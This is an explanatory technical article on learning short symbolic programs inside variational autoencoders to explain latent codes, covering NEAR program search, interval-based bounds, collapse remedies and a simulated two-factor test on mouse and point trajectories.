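# Learned symbolic programs as explanations of neural latent spaces

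## Latent spaces, factors of variation and programs that name them

A neural encoder is a network that compresses data, such as a recording of two animals moving about, into a short list of numbers called a latent code. The latent space is the set of codes that the encoder can give its inputs. The numbers are unlabeled, so an analyst can see that the third number is 1.7 for one recording and −0.4 for another without knowing which property of the recordings differs. One proposed remedy is to have a short computer program calculate part of the code, so that people can read the program to learn what that part means. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2021) built encoders of this kind in *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders*. A learning algorithm assembles the program from operations and measurements that experts chose, and a neural network supplies the rest of the code.

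Their main data set contains overhead recordings of two mice in a cage, a resident and an intruder. Tracking software marks seven points on each mouse in every frame, so a path of 21 frames consists of 588 numbers (14 points × 2 coordinates × 21 frames). The neural part of the encoder reduces these to eight numbers.

### The variational autoencoder

An encoder can learn without human labels if it is trained together with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the path from the code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an encoder-decoder pair whose training also keeps the codes close to a chosen probability distribution, the prior. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE.

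For each path x, the encoder of a VAE produces a probability distribution over codes, written q(z|x). In practice this usually means one mean and one standard deviation for each coordinate, that is, for each number in the code. During training the computer draws a code z from that distribution, and the decoder converts z into a distribution over paths, p(x|z). The prior p(z) is typically a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every coordinate. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the recorded paths:

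$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \;-\; D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log-probability the decoder gives to the original path, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve, as in the derivation in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), this term equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared difference between the recorded path and the rebuilt one. The term is low if the decoder puts the mice at opposite ends of the cage when they were touching.

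The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two coincide. For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured against the usual prior, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every path adds nothing to the term and carries no information about the path. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8, so training tends to keep it only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that. The KL term also spreads the codes over the region that the prior covers. Without it, the latent space can have empty regions, where codes decode to something meaningless.

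The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability the model gives to the path. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the gap between the two is a KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact distribution that the decoder and prior imply. Raising the bound makes the decoder a better model of mouse paths and the encoder a better approximate inverse of the decoder. Neither term depends on whether a person could name any of the coordinates.

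### Factors and entangled codes

A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data and helped to produce them. For mouse paths, plausible factors are how far apart the animals are, how fast the resident runs and which way each animal faces. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines a disentangled representation as one in which a single coordinate is sensitive to changes in a single factor and relatively unaffected by changes in the others. A code is entangled when one coordinate depends on several factors or one factor is spread over several coordinates.

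They also give a small example of the spreading, using images of one blurred dot on a black background that differ only in the dot's horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE used four coordinates for these two factors. Over much of the latent space, a small step in one coordinate shifted the dot slightly and consistently, but at certain boundaries the dot jumped or the rebuilt image contained two dots. A β-VAE, which multiplies the VAE's KL term by a number β (here 150), used two coordinates. The extra weight does not always separate the factors. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes 130 β-VAEs trained on images that varied in rotation and lighting. In the models that scored best on a measure of disentanglement, every coordinate changed both factors.

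Suppose the third coordinate of a latent code for mouse behaviour rises both when the animals come closer and when the resident speeds up. A value of 1.7 could then mean that the resident is slow and the animals are in contact, or that the resident is fast and they are a moderate distance apart, so no single name fits the coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot yield disentangled factors without assumptions about both the models and the data.

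Analysts commonly use traversals to look for meaning in a finished code. They encode one path, change one coordinate in steps while holding the others fixed, and look at what the decoder produces. Burgess and colleagues ran each coordinate from −3 to 3, and *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) describes traversals as still widely used. With the mice, the rebuilt animals might drift apart as the coordinate rises. The viewer has to choose whether to call this "distance", "loss of contact" or "end of an interaction", and another starting path might suggest another word. A traversal also shows what the decoder does, but the analyst wants to know which recorded paths get a high value, and that depends on the encoder.

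The alternative is to group the codes into clusters and watch sample clips from each. Clustering shows which paths the encoder places near one another, but it gives no rule for membership, so an expert has to guess one from the clips. Zhan and colleagues note that experts in behavioural research do this routinely, but their objection is that both methods begin after training has ended, so neither can steer the encoder towards a structure that people understand.

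### A small language and a threshold

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language whose operations and input features people choose for one field. The DSL that Zhan and colleagues used for paths can select features, add or multiply them, apply learned weights, branch with an if-then-else, and average a calculation over all frames. Specialists choose the features, which took them minutes. One behavioural expert's list for mice had eight: the speed of each mouse, the angle between each mouse's head and body, a "social angle" for each mouse, the distance from the resident's nose to the intruder's tail, and the distance between the two noses. The list limits what programs can describe. If no feature records ear posture or can serve as a proxy for it, no program in the language can sort paths by ear posture, even if it varies strongly in the data.

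A very simple program in the spirit of such a language has two lines:

```
score = average over all frames of the distance between the mice
class = "apart" if score > 50, otherwise "close"
```

This thresholding program computes one score from the input and outputs one of two classes, depending on whether the score exceeds a fixed threshold. For a two-frame recording with the mice 101 units apart in the first frame and 65 in the second, the score is 83. This exceeds the threshold of 50, so the program outputs "apart". With a threshold of 90, it would output "close" for the same recording. The threshold is a parameter, and the program's structure without its numbers is called its architecture.

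The two distances come from *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2024), whose program classifies each frame separately, with no averaging step. In the paper's example, a human has labelled the first frame "not sniffing" and the second "sniffing". The rule "sniffing if the distance is at most 50" gets the second frame wrong, while any threshold from 65 up to just under 101 gets both right. The number in a program can therefore look more precise than the data behind it. A threshold of 90, for example, does not show that mice behave differently at 89 and 91.

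Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, sets parameters by measuring how the output responds to small changes in them. A hard threshold provides almost no such signal, because moving it from 50 to 51 leaves the class of most paths unchanged and flips a few outright. The usual fix is to replace the jump with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, so that the program outputs a degree of "apart" between 0 and 1. With a gentle curve (steepness 0.1), the output for the recording with score 83 falls smoothly from 0.96 to 0.33 as the threshold rises from 50 to 90. A program whose output changes smoothly with its numerical parameters is a differentiable program, and it can train inside a VAE alongside the networks. The mouse programs that Zhan and colleagues print have the same form as the two-line example, except that each score combines two weighted features.

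### Programs inside the encoder and programs fitted afterwards

A neurosymbolic encoder computes part of the latent code with a program and the rest with a neural network. Zhan and colleagues concatenate the two parts and pass both to the decoder. The network's part is the neural remainder, which can hold whatever the program leaves out, such as the exact route each mouse took.

The program explains its own coordinate exactly, because it computes that coordinate. Given the path and the two lines above, anyone can work out the class by hand. During training, the computer instead draws the class at random, using the program's output as the probability. The two lines don't describe the neural remainder or what the decoder does with the class "close". They also rely on features that other software has already extracted from the video.

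A post-hoc explanation is a description fitted to a trained network without changing it. An analyst could train an ordinary VAE on the mouse paths, take its third coordinate and search the DSL for the program whose output follows that coordinate most closely. Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* calls this kind of procedure distillation and points out that the trained function may have no equivalent in the language, in which case the search returns the nearest program it can find. If that program agrees with the network on 95 paths out of 100, its text doesn't show which five it gets wrong, or why. The advantage of post-hoc explanation is that it works on existing networks that nobody wants to retrain.

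Training the symbolic part together with the network can also change the latent space being explained. *SJEPA* (2026) reports an example, though it involves equations for how a code evolves over time rather than an encoder program. When the network learned its coordinates for prediction alone, an accurate equation for them needed a mixture of polynomial and trigonometric terms. A much shorter equation was enough when the coordinates and the equation were trained together. This is a reason to prefer joint training if the aim is a readable model, but it doesn't help explain a particular network already in use, because joint training produces a different network.

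Research has moved towards building symbols into neural networks. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies, published between 2017 and mid-2025, that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract rules or programs from trained networks, 71 feed symbolic knowledge into training and 123 are hybrids. The last two categories grew fastest after 2020. Few of the studies tested their explanations on human subjects, even though the field is concerned with what people can understand.

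### Where the idea came from

The oldest ingredient is program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. In the classical form Chaudhuri describes, a search procedure looks through a DSL for a program that meets a logical specification. In neurosymbolic program synthesis, the programs may contain neural components, and the goal is usually to minimise a loss such as prediction error, because a program can rarely fit noisy data perfectly. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to mice whose behaviour experts had labelled frame by frame. Its program for "sniffing" uses the accelerations of the mice and how far apart they are. The program reached an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, a standard kind of network for sequences.

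The need for such programs came from the study of animal behaviour, where biologists who want to know whether a treatment changes how mice interact have traditionally watched hours of video and labelled it by hand. Software now tracks the animals, and *Sparse-View Interpretable 3D Animal Behavior Representations for Neural Encoding and Decoding* (Whiteway, Paninski and Zhang, 2026) notes that many studies represent behaviour by tracked body points or by neural codes of the video. At first, experts wrote the programs themselves. In *Task Programming* (2020), they chose short programs, such as the distance between the two noses (a sign that the mice are interacting), and a network used them as extra training signals. *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior* (2021) instead learned a program from a human annotator's labels, with a penalty on complexity, and treated it as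 a description of how that person labels.

Zhan and colleagues dropped the labels and moved the program into the encoder, a combination they believed was new. Few researchers work in this area, and Zhan, Sun, Yue and Chaudhuri also co-wrote the 2020 paper on sniffing.

### What the explanation requires

The claim to be tested is that a person can learn from a short program what a coordinate of the latent code encodes. This requires the program to capture the right factor. Mice that are close together may be sniffing, fighting or sharing a corner, and the two-line program puts all of these in one class, even if the experimenter cares about only one of them. The person must also read the program correctly, which is easy with one distance and one threshold but harder when the score multiplies two weighted features.

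Finally, the code has to depend on that factor alone. If the resident in these recordings tends to slow down whenever the intruder is near, then the class "close" also carries information about speed, although speed appears nowhere in the program. And if the eight neural coordinates still encode distance, the program describes only one of the places where the code stores distance.

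## How a program is learned inside an encoder

Gradient descent can set a program's numerical parameters, but it can't change the program's architecture, for example by turning an addition into a multiplication or swapping one feature for another. Zhan and colleagues therefore alternate between ordinary VAE training and a search over architectures. They search with NEAR (neural admissible relaxation), which Shah and colleagues had developed for behaviour with human labels.

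### The grammar and the graph of partial programs

A grammar defines the DSL by listing what may replace a hole, shown below as a question mark. For paths, the grammar of Zhan and colleagues allows six replacements:

```
?  →  x                           the input itself
   |  select_S(x)                 the features in a chosen set S
   |  op(?, ..., ?)               fixed arithmetic, such as add or multiply
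   |  f_θ(?, ..., ?)              a library function with learned parameters θ
   |  if ? then ? else ?
   |  average over frames of ?
```

The library functions in the mouse programs are affine, meaning they multiply each selected feature by a learned weight and add a learned constant, as in 0.04 × distance − 9.1. Shah and colleagues limited their library to affine functions to keep the programs readable. Their grammar can also output a separate label for every frame. An encoder must output one class for the whole path, which is why the average appears here. Both groups use a smooth version of the if-then-else so that gradients can pass through it.

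The search builds programs from the outside in. Four steps produce the architecture of one of the mouse programs that Zhan and colleagues print:

```
?
average over frames of ?
average over frames of (? × ?)
average over frames of (affine(resident's speed) × ?)
average over frames of (affine(resident's speed) × affine(nose-to-tail distance))
```

The class then depends on whether the average exceeds a threshold. Every line except the last is a partial architecture. Partial and complete architectures form a graph, with an arrow from each partial architecture to every architecture that can be made from it by applying one rule. The root is a single hole, and the complete architectures are at the ends.

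This graph grows quickly. With eight features, there are 56 ways to add or multiply two of them, and 512 ways to put a single feature in each slot of an if-then-else. Each complete architecture also needs its own training run before anyone can judge it.

Shah and colleagues favour short programs by giving every rule a structural cost. A program's structural cost, s, is the sum of the costs of the rules used to build it, and the search looks for the program with the smallest s + ζ, where ζ is the prediction error. A longer program therefore has to reduce ζ by more than its extra rules add to s.

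### An optimistic estimate for unfinished programs

A partial architecture has holes, so it can't run and has no error to measure. NEAR fills each hole with a neural network, trains the networks together with any parameters already in place, and records the resulting error. This error estimates how well the best completion could do. The estimate is optimistic if the networks are more flexible than anything the DSL could put in their place. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost is called admissible.

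The argument for this takes a few lines. Let u be a partial architecture and c any completion of it, with error ζ(c) after training. The cheapest way to finish u costs

$$J(u) = \min_{c}\left[\,s(c) - s(u) + \zeta(c)\,\right]$$

NEAR's estimate h(u) is the lowest error that u reaches with networks in its holes. Suppose that the networks can match every completion to within some small error ε, and that training finds the best weights. Then h(u) ≤ ζ(c) + ε for every completion c. Filling a hole never lowers the structural cost, so s(c) − s(u) is never negative, and therefore

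$$h(u) \;\le\; \min_{c}\,\zeta(c) + \epsilon \;\le\; J(u) + \epsilon$$

The estimate can guide A* search, a standard algorithm for finding short paths through a graph. A* keeps a list, the frontier, of architectures it has reached but not yet extended. At each step it selects the one with the lowest sum of structural cost and estimate. If that is a complete program, A* returns it and stops. When it stops, the frontier contains either an optimal program or a partial architecture that leads to one, and that entry's sum is at most the optimal cost plus ε. The returned program has the lowest sum on the frontier, so it is also within ε of the optimum.

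The following table shows a small search with invented numbers. Every program averages over frames, and each rule after that adds a penalty of 0.05. The tree leaves out squares and products that repeat another in reverse order, such as distance × speed.

| Inside the average | Structural cost | Error (or estimate) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| distance | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
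| ? × ? | 0.05 | 0.06 (estimate) | 0.11 |
| speed × ? | 0.10 | 0.08 (estimate) | 0.18 |
| angle × ? | 0.10 | 0.22 (estimate) | 0.32 |
| speed × distance | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| speed × angle | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The search first scores "speed", "distance" and "? × ?". It extends "? × ?", which has the lowest sum, and obtains "speed × ?" and "angle × ?". It then extends "speed × ?" and obtains two complete programs. "Speed × distance" now has the lowest sum on the frontier, 0.24, so the search returns it. It never tries "angle × distance", because no completion of "angle × ?" should have a sum below 0.32.

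If training the network in "speed × ?" goes badly and stops at an error of 0.25 instead of 0.08, the sum for that entry becomes 0.35. The search then returns "distance" at 0.30 and misses the better program. Underestimates only make the search take longer, but an overestimate like this one can make it miss a good branch.

Shah and colleagues describe this balance in their appendix. Networks that are too small can do worse than the programs they stand in for, which makes the estimate inadmissible. Very powerful networks can reach almost no error whatever surrounds the hole. The estimates then hardly differ between branches, and A* does no better than breadth-first search, which explores the graph level by level. Shah and colleagues tuned the network sizes to lie between these extremes. To save time, they also capped the length of the frontier and the number of children per architecture, so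 the search is no longer guaranteed to consider the optimal program.

### How NEAR compared with other searches

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on labelled recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players. They ran it with A* and with IDS-BB, a depth-first search that follows the most promising branch first and discards branches whose estimated total cost exceeds the cost of the best complete program so far. They compared NEAR with four other methods, each of which had at least as much time. Enumeration trains complete programs in order of structural cost. Monte Carlo sampling completes programs at random and follows the rule whose samples did best on average. Monte Carlo tree search also samples programs, but uses the results of earlier samples to guide later ones. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates a population of programs.

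The table gives the mean F1 score on test data over three runs. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Mice: sniffing | Mice: no behaviour of interest | Flies: seven actions | Basketball: who has the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 0.221 | 0.762 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.281 | 0.715 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
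| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.338 | 0.749 | 0.857 | 0.729 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.181 | 0.768 | 0.868 | 0.853 |
| NEAR with IDS-BB | 0.446 | 0.768 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| NEAR with A* | 0.369 | 0.764 | 0.885 | 0.918 |
| Recurrent network | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.964 | 0.950 |

NEAR's clearest lead is on sniffing, but scores on that task also varied most between runs. The standard deviation was 0.114 for NEAR with A* and 0.105 for enumeration, and the paper warns readers to repeat such runs. On the second mouse task, the genetic algorithm matched the better version of NEAR. NEAR's advantage on basketball is more convincing, because both versions beat every alternative by at least 0.046 and the standard deviations were 0.034 or less. Enumeration had a higher accuracy on sniffing than either version of NEAR (0.851 against 0.829 and 0.821), although all the searches chose their programs by F1.

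The weight on structural cost also affects which program the search finds. At the usual weight, the search for a sniffing program found one of depth eight that used position, velocity and distance and had an F1 of 0.46. At eight times that weight, it found one of depth two with an F1 of 0.22. This program predicted sniffing when the intruder was near the right side of the cage and both mice were near the bottom. It is easier to read, but it only describes where sniffing tended to happen in these recordings.

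One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS suggested that Shah and colleagues measure how far the estimates depart from admissibility and add an artificial task with a known correct program. The published experiments include neither. They show that NEAR often finds better programs than competing methods in the same time, but not how close those programs are to the best ones in the language.

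### Guaranteed bounds from intervals

Mell and colleagues object that NEAR's estimate is admissible only if the networks are large enough to represent every program in the DSL and gradient descent finds their best possible weights, and that these assumptions usually fail. Gradient descent also can't optimise accuracy or F1 directly, since both change in jumps.

Their alternative obtains its bounds without training by using abstract interpretation, which runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. In their two-frame example, the distance d is 101 units in the frame labeled "not sniffing" and 65 units in the frame labeled "sniffing". The threshold is now unknown, so the partial program is map(d ≤ ?), where ? stands for a number between 0 and 100.

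The search splits this range in half. With any threshold from 0 to 50, the program labels both frames "not sniffing", so its accuracy is exactly 1/2. With a threshold from 50 to 100, it labels the first frame correctly, but the second label depends on the threshold, so its accuracy is between 1/2 and 1. The search uses the upper end of that interval as its optimistic estimate, so it splits the range from 50 to 100 next. Thresholds from 50 to 75 still give an accuracy between 1/2 and 1, but those from 75 to 100 label both frames correctly. The search can then stop, having checked the range from 0 to 50 only once.

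The same calculation works for whole programs, because addition, multiplication and branching can all operate on intervals. If the search ends, the program it returns is optimal for the given examples to within a chosen tolerance. This guarantee does not extend to new recordings.

Mell and colleagues ran the interval method on 100 mouse trajectories. Within ten minutes it found a program for detecting sniffing with an F1 of 0.53 and proved it optimal among the programs in its search space. In the same time, a breadth-first search reached 0.50 and could not rule out the existence of a program with a perfect score. Across 17 other mouse and traffic tasks, the interval method had the better program after ten minutes on nine, tied on six and did worse on two.

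These results don't establish that intervals beat NEAR in practice, because the experiments don't compare the two directly. The F1 of 0.53 comes from the same 100 trajectories that the search used, whereas NEAR's scores come from separate test data. To keep the search manageable, Mell and colleagues also limited the size of the mouse programs, which excluded every if-then-else. An alternative exact method, based on a logic solver, was competitive only when given three or four trajectories.

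### The objective of a neurosymbolic encoder

Both searches need labels, and an encoder trained on unlabelled paths has none. Zhan and colleagues take them from the encoder itself. With z_n for the neural remainder and z_s for the program's class, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|z_n,z_s)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z_n|x)\,\|\,p(z_n)\right) - D_{KL}\left(q(z_s|x)\,\|\,p(z_s)\right)$$

The training objective is the VAE's evidence lower bound with one KL term for each part. A class is useful to the decoder if conditioning on it improves the reconstructed path.

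The prior for the class gives each of the two outcomes a probability of 1/2. If the program assigns "apart" a probability p, the KL term for that path is

$$\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The KL term is zero at p = 0.5, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) at p = 0.9, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the program is certain. Because the term is lowest at p = 0.5, a confident class must improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. The eight coordinates of the neural remainder can also store the distance between the mice, which would leave the class less to improve.

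### Alternating between training and search

With the architecture fixed, gradient descent can adjust everything else in this objective. Zhan and colleagues start with an architecture that is a single hole, so that a neural network computes the class, and make it more symbolic one rule at a time:

1. Train the whole VAE with the current architecture.
2. List every architecture that one rule can make from the current one. Put networks in any remaining holes and train each candidate to reproduce the classes that the current encoder assigns.
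3. Keep the candidate that imitates them best, and return to step 1 unless it is complete.
4. Once no holes remain, train the whole VAE a final time.

Suppose the first round produces a network that puts paths with close contact in one class and everything else in the other. In the imitation step, "average over frames of ?" might reproduce this division almost perfectly. The VAE then trains again with the new architecture, and the division may shift, perhaps because a class that also reflects speed helps the decoder more. The next imitation step copies the shifted division, for instance with "average over frames of (? × ?)".

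Each imitation step is a small distillation, but the VAE trains again between steps. If the DSL can't express the network's first division exactly, the encoder and decoder can adapt to the nearest division the DSL can express. Zhan and colleagues chose small steps because these keep training fairly stable and let them use existing tools for VAEs and supervised program search.

In NEAR's original form, the search keeps its frontier and can return to an earlier branch when a later one turns out badly. Here the labels change every time the VAE trains, so a sum computed two rounds ago reflects how well a candidate matched a division that no longer exists. Zhan and colleagues therefore drop the frontier and commit to the best child at each step, which means the guarantee of A* no longer holds. This comparison also favors unfinished programs, because they still contain flexible networks. In the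 invented table, "? × ?" looks far better than "distance" (0.11 against 0.30), and without a frontier the search could not return to "distance" if every product turned out badly. A depth limit, five for the mice, ensures that the search ends.

The search also scores candidates by how well they imitate the current classes, so even a perfect search at each step could miss the complete program that would give the best VAE. Interval search could in principle handle the imitation step, where the labels stay fixed while the search runs, but the mouse training set has 231,000 paths, and Mell and colleagues used 100.

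### Several binary programs

Mouse behaviour is hard to describe with only two classes. A program could output ten classes by computing ten scores and choosing the highest, but each score would need its own weight for every feature, so the program would contain a matrix multiplication. Zhan and colleagues considered this hard to interpret and used several binary programs instead. Three binary programs give up to eight combinations of classes, and a person can read each program separately.

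Searching for all the programs at once would take a lot of computation. If the language allowed 1,000 programs, there would be a billion ordered triples. The greedy method learns one program with the alternating procedure, fixes it, removes it from the search space and then learns the next. Three rounds would then search at most 3,000 programs in total. The VAE trains again in each round, and its decoder already receives the classes from the earlier programs, so a new program helps the reconstruction mainly if it adds information that the earlier ones leave out.

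The order in which programs are learned can affect the result. The first program has to be useful alone, and the procedure can't revise it after finding the second, even if a different pair would have described the data better. Zhan and colleagues suggest reopening one program at a time while holding the others fixed, but they leave this to future work. Removing a program from the search space excludes only that program, so after finding one based on nose-to-tail distance, the search can still find a near-duplicate based on nose-to-nose distance.

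### The cost of fitting every candidate

Zhan and colleagues list the scalability of their search as a limitation. If each of five steps compares eight candidates, learning one program takes 40 training runs, in addition to the rounds of VAE training. Work from 2026 explores ways to reduce the computation this fitting requires.

Part of the time spent on each candidate goes to compilation, which translates it into code that a computer can run and differentiate efficiently. *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) proposes compiling a single evaluator, a routine that can run any program in the language, and passing each candidate to it as data, so that gradients are available immediately for a new program. This is hard to do efficiently because the evaluator must keep track of the program's structure as well as its numbers while it runs. The paper contributes a more efficient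 way to represent both. Each candidate still needs its own gradient steps, so the method helps most when compilation takes long compared with training.

*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) reduces the number of parameter-fitting steps for most candidate programs. Language models propose changes to a program, and checks reject candidates that don't compile or have no usable gradient. The rest get only 60 fitting steps, and the best candidate from each of three separate populations gets 300. In a test on artificial data generated by a formula that takes the smaller of two declining curves, two of the three populations recovered the formula in an algebraically equivalent form. The search can discard a good formula that needs more than 60 steps before it reaches the longer fit, a risk similar to that of a badly trained network in NEAR.

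*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) represents a program as a sequence of blends of basic operations instead of a tree. It improves the blends by gradient ascent from several starting points and gradually moves each one towards a single operation. This avoids a separate fit for every architecture. But the basic operations are learned, so they don't come with names such as "distance" or "speed". This is a serious drawback for explaining a latent space, because the finished program's readability comes from the expert's choice of operations and features.

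### Two kinds of collapse

Even a well-chosen architecture can learn a class that carries no information about the path. In posterior collapse, the program gives every path the same class probabilities as the prior, 50:50, so the KL term is zero. The decoder ignores the class and relies entirely on the neural remainder. In index collapse, the program puts every path in the same class.

To counter posterior collapse, Zhan and colleagues add a penalty γ|KL − C|, which is smallest when the KL term equals a capacity target C. They do the same for the neural remainder with a separate target. For the mouse programs, C is 0.69, almost exactly ln 2, which is the largest value that a choice between two classes allows, so a program meets the target only if it classifies almost every path with near certainty. For the simulated and basketball data, the target is 0.6, which corresponds to a probability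 of about 98% for the chosen class. The full objective also contains the ordinary KL penalty twice, so if the class does not improve the reconstruction, the capacity penalty can outweigh the KL penalties only if γ is above 2.

Confidence does not prevent index collapse. Averaged over all paths, the KL term splits into two parts:

$$\text{average KL} = I(x;\,z_s) + D_{KL}\left(q(z_s)\,\|\,p(z_s)\right)$$

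The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much the class reveals about the path. The second measures how far the overall shares of the two classes, q(z_s), differ from 50:50. If the program confidently puts half the paths in each class, the first part is ln 2 and the second is zero, and if it confidently puts every path in "close", these values are swapped. Both programs meet the target of 0.69, but only the one that splits the paths gives the decoder any information about them.

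The remedy for index collapse is an adversary, a small extra network that learns to predict the program's class from the neural remainder. The encoder learns to maximize the adversary's prediction error. If the program puts every path in the class "close", the adversary is always right and its error is zero, the worst outcome for the encoder. If two classes are equally common and the remainder contains no information about them, the best adversary can do no better than chance, a cross-entropy error of ln 2.

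The adversary also discourages the remainder from storing a second copy of what the program computes. If the eight neural coordinates encode the distance between the mice, the adversary can use them to predict a class based on distance, and training penalizes the encoder for this. It also penalizes the encoder for storing a property that merely correlates with distance. Information may still remain in a form that the adversary, a small network, can't decode.

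This remedy favours dividing the data into classes of roughly equal size, whatever their true frequencies. If 10% of the paths are in one class and the remainder contains no information about which, the best adversary's error is about 0.33, less than half the error for an even split. A program that isolates a behaviour occupying a tenth of the recordings must therefore improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

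## A test with known factors: simulated trajectories

Nobody knows the true factors of variation in mouse recordings, so a program learned from them can't be checked against those factors. Zhan and colleagues therefore also ran their algorithm on simulated paths with two factors they had built in. If the algorithm works, it should learn one program for each factor, and the neural remainder should contain neither.

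### Two coin flips per path

The training set contains 10,000 paths of a single point moving in a plane, with 25 positions per path. Zhan (2022), in *New Algorithms for Programmatic Deep Learning with Applications to Behavior Modeling*, gives the recipe for generating one:

1. Draw a starting point from a bell curve around (10, 10), with a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate.
2. Draw the point's own velocity from a bell curve around zero, subject to a speed between 0.05 and 0.4 units per step.
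3. Flip a fair coin, and either add 0.4 to the horizontal velocity or subtract 0.4 from it.
4. Flip a second coin, and do the same to the vertical velocity.
5. Move the point 24 times by the resulting velocity, adding random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each coordinate at every step.

Suppose a point starts at (10.5, 9.2), its own velocity is (−0.2, 0.1), and the coin flips push it right and down. Its total velocity is (0.2, −0.3), and without jitter it would finish at (15.3, 2.0). The two flips, which Zhan describes as forces, are the planted factors, and together they divide the paths into four classes.

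### From four clusters to none

With no program in the encoder, a neural network compresses each path's 50 numbers into four. Zhan and colleagues reduced these to two to plot them, and coloured each path by where it finished. The plot contained four clusters, one for each class.

The algorithm's first program put a threshold on the final horizontal position. The neural remainder then showed only two clusters, which differed in their final vertical position. The second program put a threshold on that position, and after that the plot showed no clear clusters.

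The recipe explains why there were four clusters. The coin flips affect a path only through its total velocity, which always lies inside one of four circles of radius 0.4. The circles are centred at 0.4 or −0.4 on each axis, so neighbouring circles touch at one point but don't overlap. Any code that records total velocity accurately will contain these four groups.

Once the decoder receives the two classes, the remainder only has to supply the starting point and the point's own velocity. A second copy of one coin flip in the remainder would add as much as 0.69 nats to its KL term and hardly improve the reconstruction. The adversary also penalises such a copy, so both the KL term and the adversary favour removing the flips from the remainder. A run without the adversary could separate their effects, which the plots can't do.

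### How easily a threshold recovers the flips

The published recipe makes it possible to calculate how hard this task was. Let s be +1 if the first coin pushes the point right and −1 if it pushes the point left, and let v be the horizontal part of the point's own velocity. The final horizontal position is

$$x_{25} = x_1 + 24v + 9.6s + \text{jitter}$$

The force moves the end of the path by 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 units in either direction, so the two classes centre on 19.6 and 0.4. The point's own velocity is always below 0.4, so it can cancel almost all of the force but never reverse the direction of travel. The other two sources of variation are small. The starting position has a standard deviation of 1 and the jitter over 24 steps has one of 0.2 × √24 ≈ 0.98, which gives a combined standard deviation of 1.4.

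A threshold at 10 therefore fails only when the point's own velocity nearly cancels the force and chance carries the point across the line. For example, a point pushed right with v = −0.38 drifts only 0.48 units to the right over the whole path. If it starts at 9, it finishes near 9.5, and the program puts it in the wrong class. Averaging over all the velocities that the recipe allows gives the error rate:

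$$P(\text{error}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(-\frac{9.6 + 24v}{1.4}\right)\right] \approx 0.014$$

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below a. The program gets about 140 of the 10,000 horizontal flips wrong, and slightly under 3% of paths have an error in at least one of the two flips.

The same calculation gives the error rates for other features that a program could have used:

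| Horizontal feature | Threshold | Flips misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Final position minus starting position | 0 | 0.8% |
| Final position | 10 | 1.4% |
| Average position over the path | 10 | 2.8% |
| Position halfway along the path | 10 | 3.1% |
| Starting position | 10 | 50% |

Final position is thus a very good feature, but subtracting the starting position from it cuts the errors by about 40%, because this removes variation unrelated to the coin.

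These low error rates depend on the speed limit, which equals the force. If speeds could reach 0.8, many points would travel against the force, and a threshold on final position would misclassify nearly one flip in five. The four circles of total velocity would also overlap, so no rule could recover every flip, even from paths without jitter.

### What the experimenters supplied

The DSL for this test already contained functions that threshold the final horizontal and vertical positions. Zhan says the purpose was to demonstrate that the algorithm can learn the true factors and extract them from the neural code. The search also had a depth limit of two, compared with five for the mice. The search had to select the right functions rather than build them from simpler parts.

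The selection is still a real result because the algorithm had no labels and could identify these functions as useful only by training the VAE. After learning the horizontal threshold, it added the vertical one instead of a near-duplicate of the first, which is how the greedy method should behave.

However, the planted factors suit that method unusually well. Each has two values, like the output of a binary program, and lines up with one coordinate that the DSL can select. The flips are also independent, so learning the horizontal program first can't distort the vertical one. Real behaviour may have none of these properties, and even a force along a diagonal would require a program that combines both coordinates.

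Even without programs, an ordinary VAE had already separated the factors into four clusters. An analyst could have coloured these clusters by final position and then written down the two thresholds. The experiment therefore shows that programs can take over structure that a neural code already contains, but not that they can reveal structure the neural code would have missed.

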